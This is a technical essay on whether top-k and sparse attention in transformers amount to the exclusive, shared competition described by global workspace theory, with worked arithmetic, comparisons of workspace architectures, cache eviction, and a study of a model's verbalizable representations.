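In a layer with 1,000 positions, 8 heads and no causal mask, every position can read every other. Each position has one query per head, so the layer runs 8,000 separate contests. If each query keeps its 10 highest-scoring positions, the layer makes 80,000 selections, an average of 80 per position.

If each query selected its ten positions at random, it would miss a given position with probability 0.99. The chance that all 8,000 queries miss it is $0.99^{8000}$, or about $10^{-35}$. If all the queries selected the same ten positions instead, 990 positions would go unread. The top-k rule permits both outcomes. The table adds two cases in between, where all the queries share some positions and each selects the rest at random.

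| Places that go to shared favourites | Places filled at random | Positions that no query reads, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10^{-32}$ |
| 5 | 5 | $3 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| 9 | 1 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0 | 990 |

If every query selects the same nine positions, any two queries have at least 90 per cent of their selections in common. The layer still reads almost every position, because the 8,000 remaining selections are enough to cover nearly all of the other 991. High overlap between pairs of queries is therefore weak evidence that the layer as a whole excludes anything.

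Real queries don't choose at random, so some positions may well go unread in a real layer. Sharing one selection among all the heads, as DeepSeek Sparse Attention does, also cuts the number of selections from 8,000 to 1,000, although random choices would still leave only 0.04 positions unread on average. But a position that no query reads in one layer can still be read in a later one. The feed-forward network still updates its vector, and in the next layer the position competes again, with a new key and for new queries.

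### How content gets around a zero

Suppose that in "The trophy did not fit in the case because it was too big", the query at "big" gives "trophy" a weight of zero in every layer. In the first layer, the query at "it" gives "trophy" a weight of 0.75. In the second, the query at "big" gives "it" a weight of 0.4. Leaving aside the value matrices and the feed-forward networks, a change in the vector at "trophy" reaches "big" at 0.75 × 0.4 = 30 per cent of its size. The zero stops "big" from reading the position "trophy" directly, but the content still arrives through "it". The same mixing is why sparse weights failed to pick out the important words in Meister and colleagues' experiments.

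The number of indirect routes grows quickly with depth. With hard attention and 8 heads, each position reads up to 8 others in the first layer, so its new vector can depend on 9 positions, including itself. In the second layer, it combines its own vector with up to 8 others, each of which depends on up to 9 positions, so the result can depend on up to 81. The last column below shows what would happen if each head instead selected one winner for all its queries, so that every position read the same 8 winners.

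| Layers | Positions one vector can draw on, separate contests | Positions one vector can draw on, one contest per head |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 81 | 17 |
| 3 | 729 | 25 |
| 4 | 6,561 | 33 |

The layer reaches the upper limit in the middle column only if all the choices differ. Even if all 8 heads always chose the same position for a given query, the limit would double with each layer and pass 1,000 after ten. Making each contest stricter barely helps, since each already has a single winner, but sharing the contest keeps the number down.

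A position can also affect which position wins even if none of its content is in the winner's value. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs", the head's query at the second "Mrs" selects "Dalloway" because a head in an earlier layer has written into the vector at "Dalloway" that "Mrs" came before it. The query may give the first "Mrs" a weight of zero, even though its match with "Dalloway" depends on that word.

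### How far do the winners coincide?

Queries could still come to agree through training, and whether they do depends heavily on what the head does. The previous-word heads that Correia and colleagues found are close to winner-take-all, but in a text of 1,000 words, such a head has up to 999 different winners, one for each word after the first. Other heads follow other rules. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), heads that look for earlier copies of the current token mainly appear in early layers, previous-token heads in middle layers, and induction heads from the middle layers to the end.

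Much of the evidence on agreement comes from engineers trying to reduce the computation that attention requires, because a selection that several layers, heads or steps can share needs to be computed only once. *LongCat Sparse Attention* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined a model with full attention from the Chinese company Meituan, on texts of 8,192 tokens, and found that adjacent layers shared 57.4 per cent of their top tokens for the same query. *Multi-layer Indexer* measures overlap as the number of tokens that both layers selected divided by the number that either selected, and reports 0.42 for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 0.26 for GLM-5. At these ratios, two selections of 2,048 tokens share about 1,210 and 850 tokens respectively.

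In *AsyncSpade*, Luo, Guan and colleagues (2025) compared the tokens selected by successive queries in the same head. They ran the language model Qwen3-32B on competition mathematics problems and took the top eighth of the earlier tokens for each query. A new query shared over 40 per cent of its selection with each of the 16 queries before it.

| Selections compared | Model | Tokens in common | Expected by chance |
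|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring layers, same query | Meituan model (Zan and colleagues) | 57% | 25–33%, if each selection has 2,048 tokens |
| Neighbouring layers, same query | DeepSeek-V3.2 (*Multi-layer Indexer*) | 59% | 2–13% |
| Neighbouring layers, same query | GLM-5 (*Multi-layer Indexer*) | 41% | 2–13% |
| Queries up to 16 tokens apart, same head | Qwen3-32B (Luo and colleagues) | Over 40% | 12.5% |

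The overlap is well above chance in every row but far from the complete agreement that a shared contest would produce. In the example above, almost every position was still read even with 90 per cent agreement.

Heads within a layer may agree more. Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *ProxyAttn*, took the 1,024 tokens that one head of Llama 3.1 8B weighted most heavily in an 8,000-token text and found that, outside the first layer, the other heads gave most of their attention to the same tokens. The heads differed mainly in how widely they spread their weight, and scores from a single averaged head were enough to choose text blocks for all 32. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Less Is More*, found that the top 4,000 or so tokens of Qwen3-8B's heads overlapped substantially on mathematics problems. They therefore argue that a token's importance is "a global property, not a head-local one".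 When they made all heads use one selection, accuracy matched or exceeded that of full attention.

Both studies looked at large selections, an eighth of the text in the first and about a fifth in the second. Heads that select the same fifth of a text can still give the most weight to different tokens within it. Other evidence, such as the greater variety among heads in Correia and colleagues' sparse models, suggests that heads specialise. *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention* (2025) compared the heads' output vectors instead of their weights, and found that each head in a layer tended to centre on a different token.

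Heads also differ in how much their successive queries agree. In *FlexiCache*, Takbir, Alikhani and colleagues (2025) measured how many of a head's top blocks of tokens stay the same from one generated token to the next, after subtracting the overlap expected by chance. In Llama 3.1 8B, some heads kept largely the same blocks for many steps while others kept changing them. On each of eight tasks, they labelled the least stable quarter of heads "unstable". The unstable sets for two different tasks shared about 80 per cent of their heads, against 25 per cent expected by chance. Agreement between successive queries therefore seems to depend more on the head than on the text.

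### What the queries agree on

The most recent tokens are one of two kinds of position that account for much of the agreement between queries. In Zan and colleagues' model, a few initial tokens plus a window of recent ones received about 83 per cent of the attention. But the window moves with the query. It covers 1,024 tokens in their design, so two queries 2,000 tokens apart have no recent token in common. Neighbouring queries attend to the same recent tokens because their windows overlap, so this agreement isn't evidence of what the whole model is processing.

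The other is the attention sink, a position, often the first token of the text, that attracts a large share of attention from many queries whatever its content. Sinks are common in language models and also occur in other transformers. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) found that in seven of ten models that process images and text, sinks held a quarter to four fifths of the attention within an image at the layer where they were strongest. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) found that in the translation model NLLB-200, the marker that ends the source sentence receives about 83 per cent of the attention from the translation to the source, and the words with content get about 12 per cent.

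A sink draws attention from many queries but carries little content for the model to share. *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* (2026) tested whether a simple classifier could recover a text's topic from the vectors at different positions. At the strongest sinks, the classifier did no better than chance, and the positions that did reveal the topic attracted hundreds of times less attention. Moving the special token that starts a text to position 8 also moved the sink there in both models tested, so the sink follows a particular token instead of the text's meaning. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) also finds that sinks don't depend on meaning, and that the sink's value vector varies much less than those of other tokens.

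Softmax weights must add up to one, so even when nothing is relevant to a query, its weight has to go somewhere. A position with almost nothing to pass on is a harmless place for it, so *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) counts attention to sinks as abstention. Sparsemax, entmax and top-k weights also add up to one, so they don't remove this reason for having a sink. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) cautions that no single mechanism explains sinks in all models.

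*Retrofitting Unbounded Context* measured where attention went, excluding sinks, for all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B, an open language model, over 102,400 queries. Tokens with content at least 65 places back received 18.4 per cent of this attention, and the query's own token received 7.2 per cent. Nearly half of the heads attended mainly to distant content, and most of the others attended mainly to nearby tokens.

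### Only one query produces the next token

One could object that these counts include thousands of contests that don't matter. A language model generating text predicts the next token from the vector at the last position alone, and *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) explains that each step needs a query only for that position. A zero weight for that query could then keep a content out of what the model writes next.

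Far fewer queries are relevant when only the current token's are counted. Mistral-7B computes 1,024 queries per generated token, one for each head, compared with about two million for a whole text of 2,048 tokens. In GLM-5, the heads of a layer share a selection, so its 78 layers together select at most 78 × 2,048 = 159,744 different tokens for each generated token. In the longest input tested in *Multi-layer Indexer*, with 199,680 tokens, the current token's queries therefore gave at least 39,936 tokens a weight of exactly zero in every layer. The number must be higher, because neighbouring layers often choose the same tokens.

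Some designs reuse a selection across layers. GLM-5.2 uses one indexer for every four sparse layers, as *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports, and the layers in *Less Is More* reuse a selection from just two layers. But Zan and colleagues lost accuracy on long texts when four layers shared one selection, though not when two did. They note that *IndexCache* (2026), which tested the same idea on a different model, found almost no loss with four.

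After the first layer, the keys and values that the last query reads are computed from vectors that already include what their positions read in lower layers. In the hard-attention example with four layers and 8 heads, the last position's queries choose at most 32 positions, yet its vector can draw on up to 6,561, nearly all of them chosen by other queries. In GLM-5, one of the 39,936 rejected tokens can still reach the output through any selected token that read it in a lower layer. *KV Cache Compression Through the Lens of Transform Coding* (2026) points out that self-attention is the only step that passes information between tokens. The zeros would therefore keep a content out only if no chain of nonzero weights led from it to the last position.

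A rejected token's content may barely reach the prediction through other tokens, because the value matrices and feed-forward networks may discard most of it and a chain of small weights may pass on very little. One could measure the effect by changing the rejected token and observing whether the prediction changes. The zeros in the last query's weights don't measure it, because they cover only the last link of each chain.

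The last position also changes with every generated token, and each new query makes its own selection. *Moment-KV* (2026) found in Llama 3.1 that some tokens attract attention over many steps, lose it temporarily while the model works on a local detail, and later regain it. *LouisKV* (2025) found that neighbouring output tokens within one coherent stretch of text largely agree in what they attend to, and *DeferKV* (2026) found that the attention of queries in the prompt doesn't fully predict what the model reads while it writes its answer. A content that loses for one token of a sentence can therefore win for the next. In workspace theory, the result of the shared contest holds for the whole system and lasts for a while. Selection by the current token's query has neither property. Deleting a token's stored key and value, which some systems do to save memory, comes closer, because no later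 query can read them.

### What assessments of transformers say about local selection

Several assessments of transformers against workspace theory identify this locality as the problem. The objection in *From cacophony to hierarchy* is that transformers lack real competition because attention computes relevance for all tokens in parallel. The paper also notes that emotion-related representations are local to a token position and that the model recalls them later through attention. A later query can therefore retrieve a content that the current query ignores.

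Tait, Rode and Bensemann (2026), in *Evaluating Global Workspace Markers in Contemporary LLM Systems*, turn global workspace theory into six markers. One marker requires a process that admits a few contents to a shared state and prevents the others from having comparable influence during that cycle. They rate transformers as only partly meeting it, because selection is "distributed and soft". Exact zeros would make selection less soft but leave it just as distributed. On another marker, capacity, they rate transformers as weak because no rule limits how many items enter the shared state. Top-k attention limits only what each query reads. In the layer described above, each query keeps 10 positions, but the layer has 80,000 places in total. Tait and colleagues have low confidence in several of their ratings, since they infer most of them from the general architecture without inspecting the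 models' internal workings.

Jahshan, Ben Ishay and Yavits (2026), in *MANAR*, similarly describe standard attention as unconstrained communication between all positions, without the bottleneck that the theory requires. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote a passage that gives a practical reason for a bottleneck, since pairwise interaction becomes resource-intensive as a system grows. Sparse attention saves resources, as a workspace is supposed to, by cutting the number of pairs per query, but it doesn't pool information in one place. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), suggests that a system with enough capacity might not need a workspace to be conscious, since it could give many subsystems large amounts of information directly. If he is right, the lack of a shared contest would count against transformers having a workspace, but not necessarily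 against their being conscious.

The residual stream is the usual candidate for the shared state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the case for it weak because the stream is not a clear bottleneck, but says a small part of the stream may act as one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) is more favourable, noting that attention heads write compressed information into parts of the stream that all later layers can read, at least while the model processes a single token. But each position has its own stream. Content that one query selects and adds to its stream is available to every later layer at that position, while a query at any other position gets it only by selecting that position or another that has already read it.

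## What happens when all parts of a model compete for one shared space?

If all parts of a model must communicate through one small space, a single competition for that space determines what every part receives. Content that gets a weight of exactly zero reaches none of them, which sparse attention alone can't ensure. Researchers have built several models with such a space, but most of them give losing content a low weight instead of zero or let the parts exchange information another way.

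### One slot for four modules

Suppose four modules hold the values 10, 20, 30 and 40. In ordinary attention, each module has its own query and its own set of weights. In a shared design, the workspace has a single query, which in this example gives the modules the scores from the running example, 2, 1.5, 0.5 and −1. The weighted average of their values goes into a single slot that every module reads. The table shows how the value the other modules read changes when module 4's value jumps from 40 to 140.

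| | Softmax | Top-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Each module has its own query | Every module's input changes | Only the modules that selected module 4 see a change |
| One query fills one shared slot | Every module's input rises by 2.6 | No module sees a change |

With softmax, the shared slot moves from 16.4 to 19.0, so sharing it spreads the losing module's influence to all the others. With top-2 selection, the slot stays at 13.8. Only exact zeros and a shared slot together keep module 4's content from all the other modules.

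### Writing to the workspace and reading from it

Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built this kind of workspace into transformers and networks of separate recurrent modules. They call the competing parts specialists, and in a transformer each position is a specialist. The workspace has a few slots, each holding one vector, and their main transformer experiments used eight.

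At each layer, the specialists first compete to write. Each slot computes a query from its current content, and each specialist computes a key and a value. With the queries in a matrix $Q$, the keys in $K$ and the values in $V$, the new material for the slots is

$$\tilde M = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q K^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V .$$

This is soft competition, in which every specialist writes a little. In the alternative, top-k competition, only the k specialists with the highest scores write. A gate then mixes the new material with what the slots already held:

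$$M_{\text{new}} = I \odot \tanh(\tilde M) + F \odot M_{\text{old}} ,$$

where $I$ and $F$ are learned numbers between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry.

In the second step, every specialist computes its own query, compares it with the slots and adds a weighted average of their contents to its vector. This reading step uses softmax, so every slot contributes to every specialist's average, whereas a sparse function would let a specialist ignore a slot entirely.

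The design also saves computation. With 256 image patches and eight slots, one head computes about 4,000 scores for writing and reading together, compared with about 65,000 when every patch attends to every other.

With top-k writing, the losing specialists add nothing to the slots directly. They can still have a small effect on how much old content a slot keeps, because the gate formula uses an average over the inputs of all specialists.

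The gate helps winners stay in the workspace. If $F$ is 0.9 and nothing new enters, a slot still holds 59 per cent of its content after five layers, compared with 3 per cent if $F$ is 0.5. Goyal and colleagues found that training converged much more slowly on questions about coloured shapes when they reset the workspace at every layer. Because the slots' queries come from their content, what the workspace holds also influences what enters next, which is one of Butlin and Long's four conditions. But a slot can keep its content whether or not any specialist uses it, unlike the workspace in Baars's account.

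### One workspace per position

When a model generates a sequence one element at a time, earlier positions must not receive information from later ones. A single workspace that all positions write to and read from would break this rule, so Goyal and colleagues keep a separate version of the workspace for each position, and the positions no longer share one competition.

In one experiment, a network generated images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel. It divided each position's vector among four mechanisms, which competed for two slots. Each layer with this competition held 1,024 separate contests, one for each pixel of the 32 × 32 image. The mechanisms at one position shared a result, but different positions could have different winners. The workspace still helped some mechanisms specialise in the digits and others in the background. It also lowered the error from 0.000050 to 0.000042,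 compared with 0.000058 for an ordinary transformer.

A language model built this way would have one contest per token in each layer. It could keep a single workspace by updating the same slots as each token arrives, but then it would have to process the tokens in order and would lose the parallel processing that lets transformers train quickly.

### Does it matter whether the losers get exactly zero?

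Goyal and colleagues compared soft and top-k competition on CATER, a set of videos in which objects move around a 6 × 6 grid and sometimes cover one another. The model had to predict which cell held a particular object at the end. The percentages below are the shares of videos for which the correct cell was the model's top prediction, or among its top five.

| Model | First choice | First five |
|---|---|---|
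| Transformer without a workspace | 70.83 | 87.8 |
| Workspace, soft competition | 71.33 | 88.3 |
| Workspace, top-5 competition | 71.07 | 88.6 |

Soft and top-5 competition performed almost identically, and the gain in first-choice accuracy over the ordinary transformer is about as large as the reported spread of 0.44 points. The comparison was also easy for soft competition, because each video became a sequence of only ten inputs and top-5 competition excluded at most half of them. If each of the eight slots chose its own five, together they could have admitted all ten.

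The number of slots mattered much more in another experiment, where the model predicted the paths of bouncing balls. The base model was SCOFF, a modular network whose parts normally communicate in pairs. The second column of the next table shows how well the model told the balls apart, where 1 is perfect separation and 0 is chance.

| Slots | Separation of the balls | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
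| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

A workspace with two slots did worse than no workspace, and one with ten slots did little better. These results come from one task and one type of network, but they fit Kanai's formal account, in which a workspace should be much smaller than the number of specialists and still keep several distinguishable channels.

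Goyal and colleagues trained networks of ten modules on one Atari game and then on another. Across 36 pairs of games, the version with a workspace had a median score 1.13 times that of the version without one on the first game and 1.11 times on the second.

### When thousands compete

Exact zeros seem to matter more when there are many competitors. *Associative Transformer* (Sun, Ochiai and colleagues, 2025) adds a workspace layer to image classifiers. The layer's memory has 32 learned vectors in most experiments, and each vector acts as a query. The layer pools the patches of all the images in a training batch, so 512 small images of 64 patches each produce 32,768 competing patches. Top-k selection keeps 512 of them, about 1.6 per cent. The winners change the memory slowly, contributing a tenth of the new content at each step before rescaling. Every patch in the batch then reads from the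 updated memory through one step of a Hopfield network, which pulls a state towards stored patterns.

They removed one component at a time and measured the average accuracy on two sets of small photographs and a triangle-detection task.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Complete model | 79.70 |
| Memory reset in every pass through the training data | 79.12 |
| Hopfield step replaced with ordinary attention | 78.48 |
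| No workspace layer | 77.40 |
| Dense attention in place of top-k | 73.75 |
| No self-attention between patches | 73.31 |

The model performed worse with dense attention in place of top-k than with no workspace layer. A likely reason is that dense attention spreads its weight over too many patches. Suppose one patch scores 5 above all the others, as in the earlier example. Among the ten inputs of the CATER experiment, softmax would give it 94 per cent of the weight and top-5 selection 97 per cent. Among 32,768 patches, softmax would give it less than half a per cent and top-512 selection about 23 per cent. Softmax over so many patches, most of them from unrelated images, comes close to a plain average. Replacing top-k with dense attention may have changed more than which weights are zero, so the six-point drop doesn't exactly measure the effect of the zeros.

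The competition is less exclusive than the top-k rule suggests. If each of the 32 memory vectors selects its own 512 patches, together they can select up to 16,384, or half the pool. Sun and colleagues also added a loss that grows when some patches get much more attention than others or are selected more often. This loss spreads the selections over more patches, whereas the competition for a shared space that workspace theory describes would concentrate them.

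The memory also changes only during training. When the trained model classifies a new image, its patches read from a fixed memory and cannot write to it. The competition therefore determines what the model learns in the long run, whereas in workspace theory it determines what the system is working with at the moment. The patches can also communicate through the ordinary self-attention in each block of the network, and self-attention was the most valuable component in the table.

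Goyal and colleagues reported that transformers with a workspace learned to detect equilateral triangles faster and more accurately than ordinary ones. When Sun and colleagues rebuilt that design, it scored 91.66 per cent on the triangle task, against 99.47 for a small ordinary vision transformer. The ordinary model had about 15 million parameters and the rebuilt one 2.2 million, so size may explain much of the gap. On questions about how objects relate to one another, the rebuilt model scored 73.43 per cent, while ordinary transformers of several sizes scored at most 63.35. Sun and colleagues' own model reached 80.03.

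### Workspaces in which every input wins a little

Some designs share the contest but make it soft. MANAR, the system of Jahshan and colleagues, replaces a transformer's attention layer with two stages. The layer first retrieves a fixed number $m$ of learned concepts from a memory. Each concept has a query, and the layer uses it to blend the concept's own value $c_i$ with the values $v_j$ of all $n$ input tokens:

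$$r_i = S_{i,0}\, c_i + \sum_{j=1}^{n} S_{i,j}\, v_j ,$$

with softmax weights $S$. In the second stage, each token reads all $m$ of these blended vectors, along with a window of neighbouring tokens.

The workspace stays the same size regardless of input length, so computation grows in proportion to the input's length instead of its square. Jahshan and colleagues report speed-ups of up to 14.8 times and accuracy that matches or exceeds strong baselines on language, images and speech, including 83.9 per cent on the image benchmark ImageNet-1K. Their layer can also reuse the weights of a trained transformer, which avoids training everything from scratch.

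MANAR uses top-k selection only to choose which memory cells make up a concept. The input tokens compete under softmax, so each one contributes something to every blended vector. If the scores stay in a fixed range, the weights shrink as the input gets longer, as in any softmax layer, and each blended vector moves towards an average of the whole text. The limited workspace forces the model to compress its input without excluding any token.

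Rufin VanRullen's group concentrates on broadcast. In *Semi-Supervised Multimodal Representation Learning through a Global Workspace* (2024), Devillers, Maytié and VanRullen connected an image network to a language network through a single shared vector. They trained the connections partly by requiring content translated from one format to the other and back to match the original. The system needed four to seven times fewer matched pairs of images and descriptions than one trained only on such pairs. The experiments tested whether a shared format helps modules use one another's information, and involved little competition for entry.

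Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen added selection in *Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information through a Global Workspace* (2025). Their model adds two numbers using an input module, a module that increases a number by one, and an output module. A recurrent network controls the gates between these modules and the workspace. To add 2 to 3, it can load the 3, send it through the increment module twice and pass the result to the output. The model had fewer parameters than the recurrent networks and transformers they compared it with, and did better on sums it hadn't seen in training. The controller selects content based on what the next step requires, not on the content's own strength. A rejected module has zero influence only if its gate closes completely.

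### Does the model use what the workspace broadcasts?

A network with a workspace might not use it. He and Wu (2026), in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*, tested this with a small language model whose four modules can exchange information only through a workspace. One module reads who holds each object, and another reads where each person is. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module has to send the second the fact that Jeff has the football, and the second then has to look up Jeff's location.

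In each of four rounds, every module produces a message. All modules then receive a mixture of the four messages and an empty option, weighted by softmax. Most of the weight can go to the empty option, but softmax still gives every module's message some. The models answered 98 per cent of new two-step questions correctly. Switching off the workspace reduced accuracy by 69 to 78 points.

He and Wu then replaced the first module's message with one from another input, in which Bill held the football. The second module would give Bill's location in the present input if it used the message to search its own memory, and his location in the other input if it merely passed on an answer worked out elsewhere. It gave his location in the present input in 97.2 per cent of 2,048 cases, compared with 0.4 per cent when they left the message unchanged. In a variant with three receiving modules, replacing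 one message made all three give the matching answer in 84 per cent of cases. These results show broadcast in a strong sense, since several modules each combine the same content with information stored only in that module.

The result didn't depend on competition. He and Wu also trained models with every weight fixed at one fifth, so that messages could not compete, and the replaced messages still redirected the answers. A message at one fifth of its strength may remain readable among only four modules but might not among thousands.

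A path around the workspace can matter more. In two other models, one module read all the records and the output could also read the workspace directly. When the modules received nothing from the workspace, 2,017 of 2,048 answers were still correct, because that one module could do the reasoning alone. In Kanai's terms, only part of a workspace's potential capacity to receive and send becomes actual mediation between specialists.

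But a model may still use its workspace when it has a bypass. When He and Wu gave two models a second learned route between the modules, switching off the workspace lost them only 22 and 6 correct answers out of 512. Yet replacing a message changed 76 and 134 answers to the ones the new content implied, compared with 3 and 2 for random noise of the same size. Self-attention in the classifiers of Sun and colleagues and the local window in MANAR are also second routes. The classifiers scored six points lower without self-attention, so the patches clearly used it, but this doesn't show what the workspace contributed.

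### Discarding tokens for every later query

A model can also exclude a piece of content from many queries at once without a workspace by deleting it. A language model's KV cache grows in proportion to the length of the input. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) gives the example of a model whose cache takes 1.25 GiB at 4,000 tokens and 40 GiB at 128,000. At a million tokens, the same model would need more than 300 GiB for a single request. Many systems therefore evict some stored tokens.

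H2O (Zhenyu Zhang and colleagues, 2023) adds up the attention each stored token has received so far, keeps the tokens with the highest totals along with the most recent ones, and drops the rest. SnapKV (2024) ranks a prompt's tokens by the attention they get from the last part of the prompt.

Eviction removes tokens permanently, whereas top-k attention selects again for each query. If a top-k layer selects 2,048 of 100,000 stored tokens, the next query can still use any of the other 97,952. If a system keeps only 2,048 tokens, all later queries are limited to those, even if the text turns to a subject that only an evicted token mentions. This is a real risk because, as *Moment-KV* found, tokens can regain attention after losing it.

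Token pruning goes further by removing positions from the computation. *An Image is Worth 1/2 Tokens After Layer 2* (2024) describes a method for models that process images and text. After an early layer, the method ranks the image tokens by the attention they receive and removes the lowest-ranked ones from all later layers.

Deletion still isn't a contest for a shared workspace. By the time a system drops a token, other tokens have usually attended to it, so some of its content remains in their vectors. An eviction rule may also run separately in each layer or head, so a token can be deleted from one and kept in another. Keeping a token only makes it available, and each later query can still give it a weight near zero, or exactly zero under a sparse function.

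### What the zeros contribute and what the bottleneck contributes

The table rates these designs on the five tests for workspace-like selection, with ordinary top-k attention for comparison.

| Design | Exclusion | All-or-none entry | Sustained winner | Shared contest | Broadcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k attention | Yes, for one query | Abrupt, but winners blend | No | No | No |
| Goyal and colleagues, top-k writing | Almost, since losers affect the gate | Abrupt, but winners blend | Partly, through the gate | Yes for images, one per position in generation | Yes |
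| Goyal and colleagues, soft writing | No | No | Partly, through the gate | As above | Yes |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes, during training | Abrupt selection, gradual effect | Yes, as learned memory | Across a training batch | Yes, of learned memory |
| Jahshan and colleagues (MANAR) | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| He and Wu | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen | If a gate closes fully | Depends on the gates | Up to the controller | Yes, through one controller | Yes, to the modules it selects |
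| Cache eviction | From later queries | Yes | Until eviction | For later queries, often per head | No |
| Token pruning | From later layers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Exclusion requires a hard cut, whether by top-k selection, a closed gate or deletion, and a narrow workspace alone doesn't make one. MANAR compresses a text of any length into the same few vectors, but every token still contributes to each of them. In the four-module example, no module can recover the four original values from a slot that holds 16.4, but this obscures the winner's value as much as the losers'.

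How far the exclusion reaches depends on the bottleneck. A top-k layer fails the shared-contest and broadcast tests however small k is, while designs with a common workspace can pass both using softmax. Eviction and pruning are the clearest evidence that the two properties are separate, because they make what they remove unavailable to many queries or layers without broadcasting what remains.

The performance results suggest that exact zeros help more when more inputs compete. They made no visible difference among ten inputs but probably helped among tens of thousands, whereas the number of slots had a large effect even in a small model. Neither exact zeros nor a limited number of slots makes a winner last, which requires a memory such as the gate in the slots. A model with both exact zeros and a shared workspace can still pass losing content from one part to another if it also keeps ordinary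 attention, as the classifiers of Sun and colleagues do.

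## Can exclusive selection appear in a model whose attention is dense?

Something close to exclusive selection can probably appear in a model whose attention is dense. A network with many layers can settle on one of two competing contents even if no attention weight is zero, because each layer can widen a small difference passed on by the previous one. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports behaviour of this kind in Anthropic's Claude models. The role of the models' attention is less clear. The paper refers to transformers with attention heads, attention patterns, and query and key projections, but these terms fit softmax, entmax and top-k attention equally well, so they don't establish that the models' attention is dense.

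### Words that a model is ready to say

Gurnee and colleagues wanted to find the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words. They asked how a small change in the residual stream at one position would alter the final layer's vectors at that position and all later ones. Averaging the answer over a thousand text passages gave one matrix per layer:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

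Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $t'$ runs over $t$ and every later position. Multiplying a vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's output step scores every token in the vocabulary. Each token therefore has its own direction in the residual stream. A vector that points along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more likely to produce that word at some point, though not necessarily next. Gurnee and colleagues call this method the Jacobian lens, or J-lens.

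The J-space is the set of vectors formed by combining a few of these directions, usually up to 25, with no negative coefficients. The limit is part of the method, so a zero coefficient for a word doesn't imply that the model itself has removed the word's content.

The J-space part accounts for at most 10 per cent of the variance in the model's vectors, but it has a disproportionate effect on what the model can report. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category such as sports and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues replaced part of the model's internal representation of that item with the corresponding part for another item. The new item appeared among the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials when they swapped the J-space part, and in 5 per cent when they swapped the part outside the J-space at the same strength.

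Information outside the J-space still affects behaviour. For example, the length of a line of text influences where the model breaks the line, but the character count appears in the J-space only when the task requires it. Similarly, in workspace theory, contents that lose the competition for the workspace remain active outside it.

### Two countries in one vector

The experiment closest to winner-take-all selection used deliberately ambiguous words. Gurnee and colleagues took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and filled the gap with a blend of two countries' token encodings, $(1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A$. They combined 16 pairs of countries with 40 sentences and raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 each time. At every layer, they measured how far the vector at that position had moved from its value for pure B towards its value for pure A:

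$$\text{share} = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_B)\cdot(h_A - h_B)}{\lVert h_A - h_B\rVert^2}.$$

The share is always 0 at $\alpha = 0$ and 1 at $\alpha = 1$, but how it changed in between depended on the layer. In the early layers, it rose smoothly, roughly in proportion to $\alpha$. From about layer 38, it stayed near 0 until $\alpha$ reached a threshold, then jumped to near 1. Layer numbers in the paper are percentages of the model's depth.

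The J-lens showed a similar pattern. After a few layers, it began to detect unambiguous countries but not ambiguous ones. By layer 38, one of the two countries ranked high even for the most ambiguous blends. At that level of ambiguity, the 640 combinations fell into two groups, each favouring one country, and the split was clearer in the J-space than in the whole vector.

Exact zeros in the attention weights could not have made this choice directly, because they select among positions and both countries are in the same vector. A first-layer head that reads this vector with weight $w$ and value matrix $V$ receives $wV\big((1-\alpha)e_B + \alpha e_A\big)$. If $\alpha$ is 0.6, the mixture is 60 per cent A and 40 per cent B for any positive $w$, and a weight of zero removes both countries. Attention could still help indirectly, because the blend also changes the query at that position, and a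 query closer to A's may gather different information from the rest of the sentence.

### How layers can pick a winner without zeros

The feed-forward networks between the attention layers are nonlinear, and a small example shows how a series of them could produce the pattern. Suppose a vector holds A and B with strengths that add up to 1, and let $d$ be A's lead over B. Each feed-forward network multiplies the lead by 1.5, up to a limit of 1 in either direction:

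$$d \leftarrow \min\big(1, \max(-1,\ 1.5\,d)\big).$$

Four ReLU neurons and a constant are enough to compute the change in $d$ exactly. The table shows A's share of the vector through successive networks.

| A's share in the input | After 2 networks | After 4 | After 8 | After 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.275 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.51 | 0.523 | 0.551 | 0.756 | 1 |
| 0.55 | 0.613 | 0.753 | 1 | 1 |
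| 0.60 | 0.725 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

After two networks, the share still follows the input closely. After twelve, it jumps from 0 to 1 where the input passes 0.5. The example uses no attention. An exact tie would remain a tie, but a sentence that made A even slightly more plausible would make A win. This could explain why the most ambiguous blends fell into two groups.

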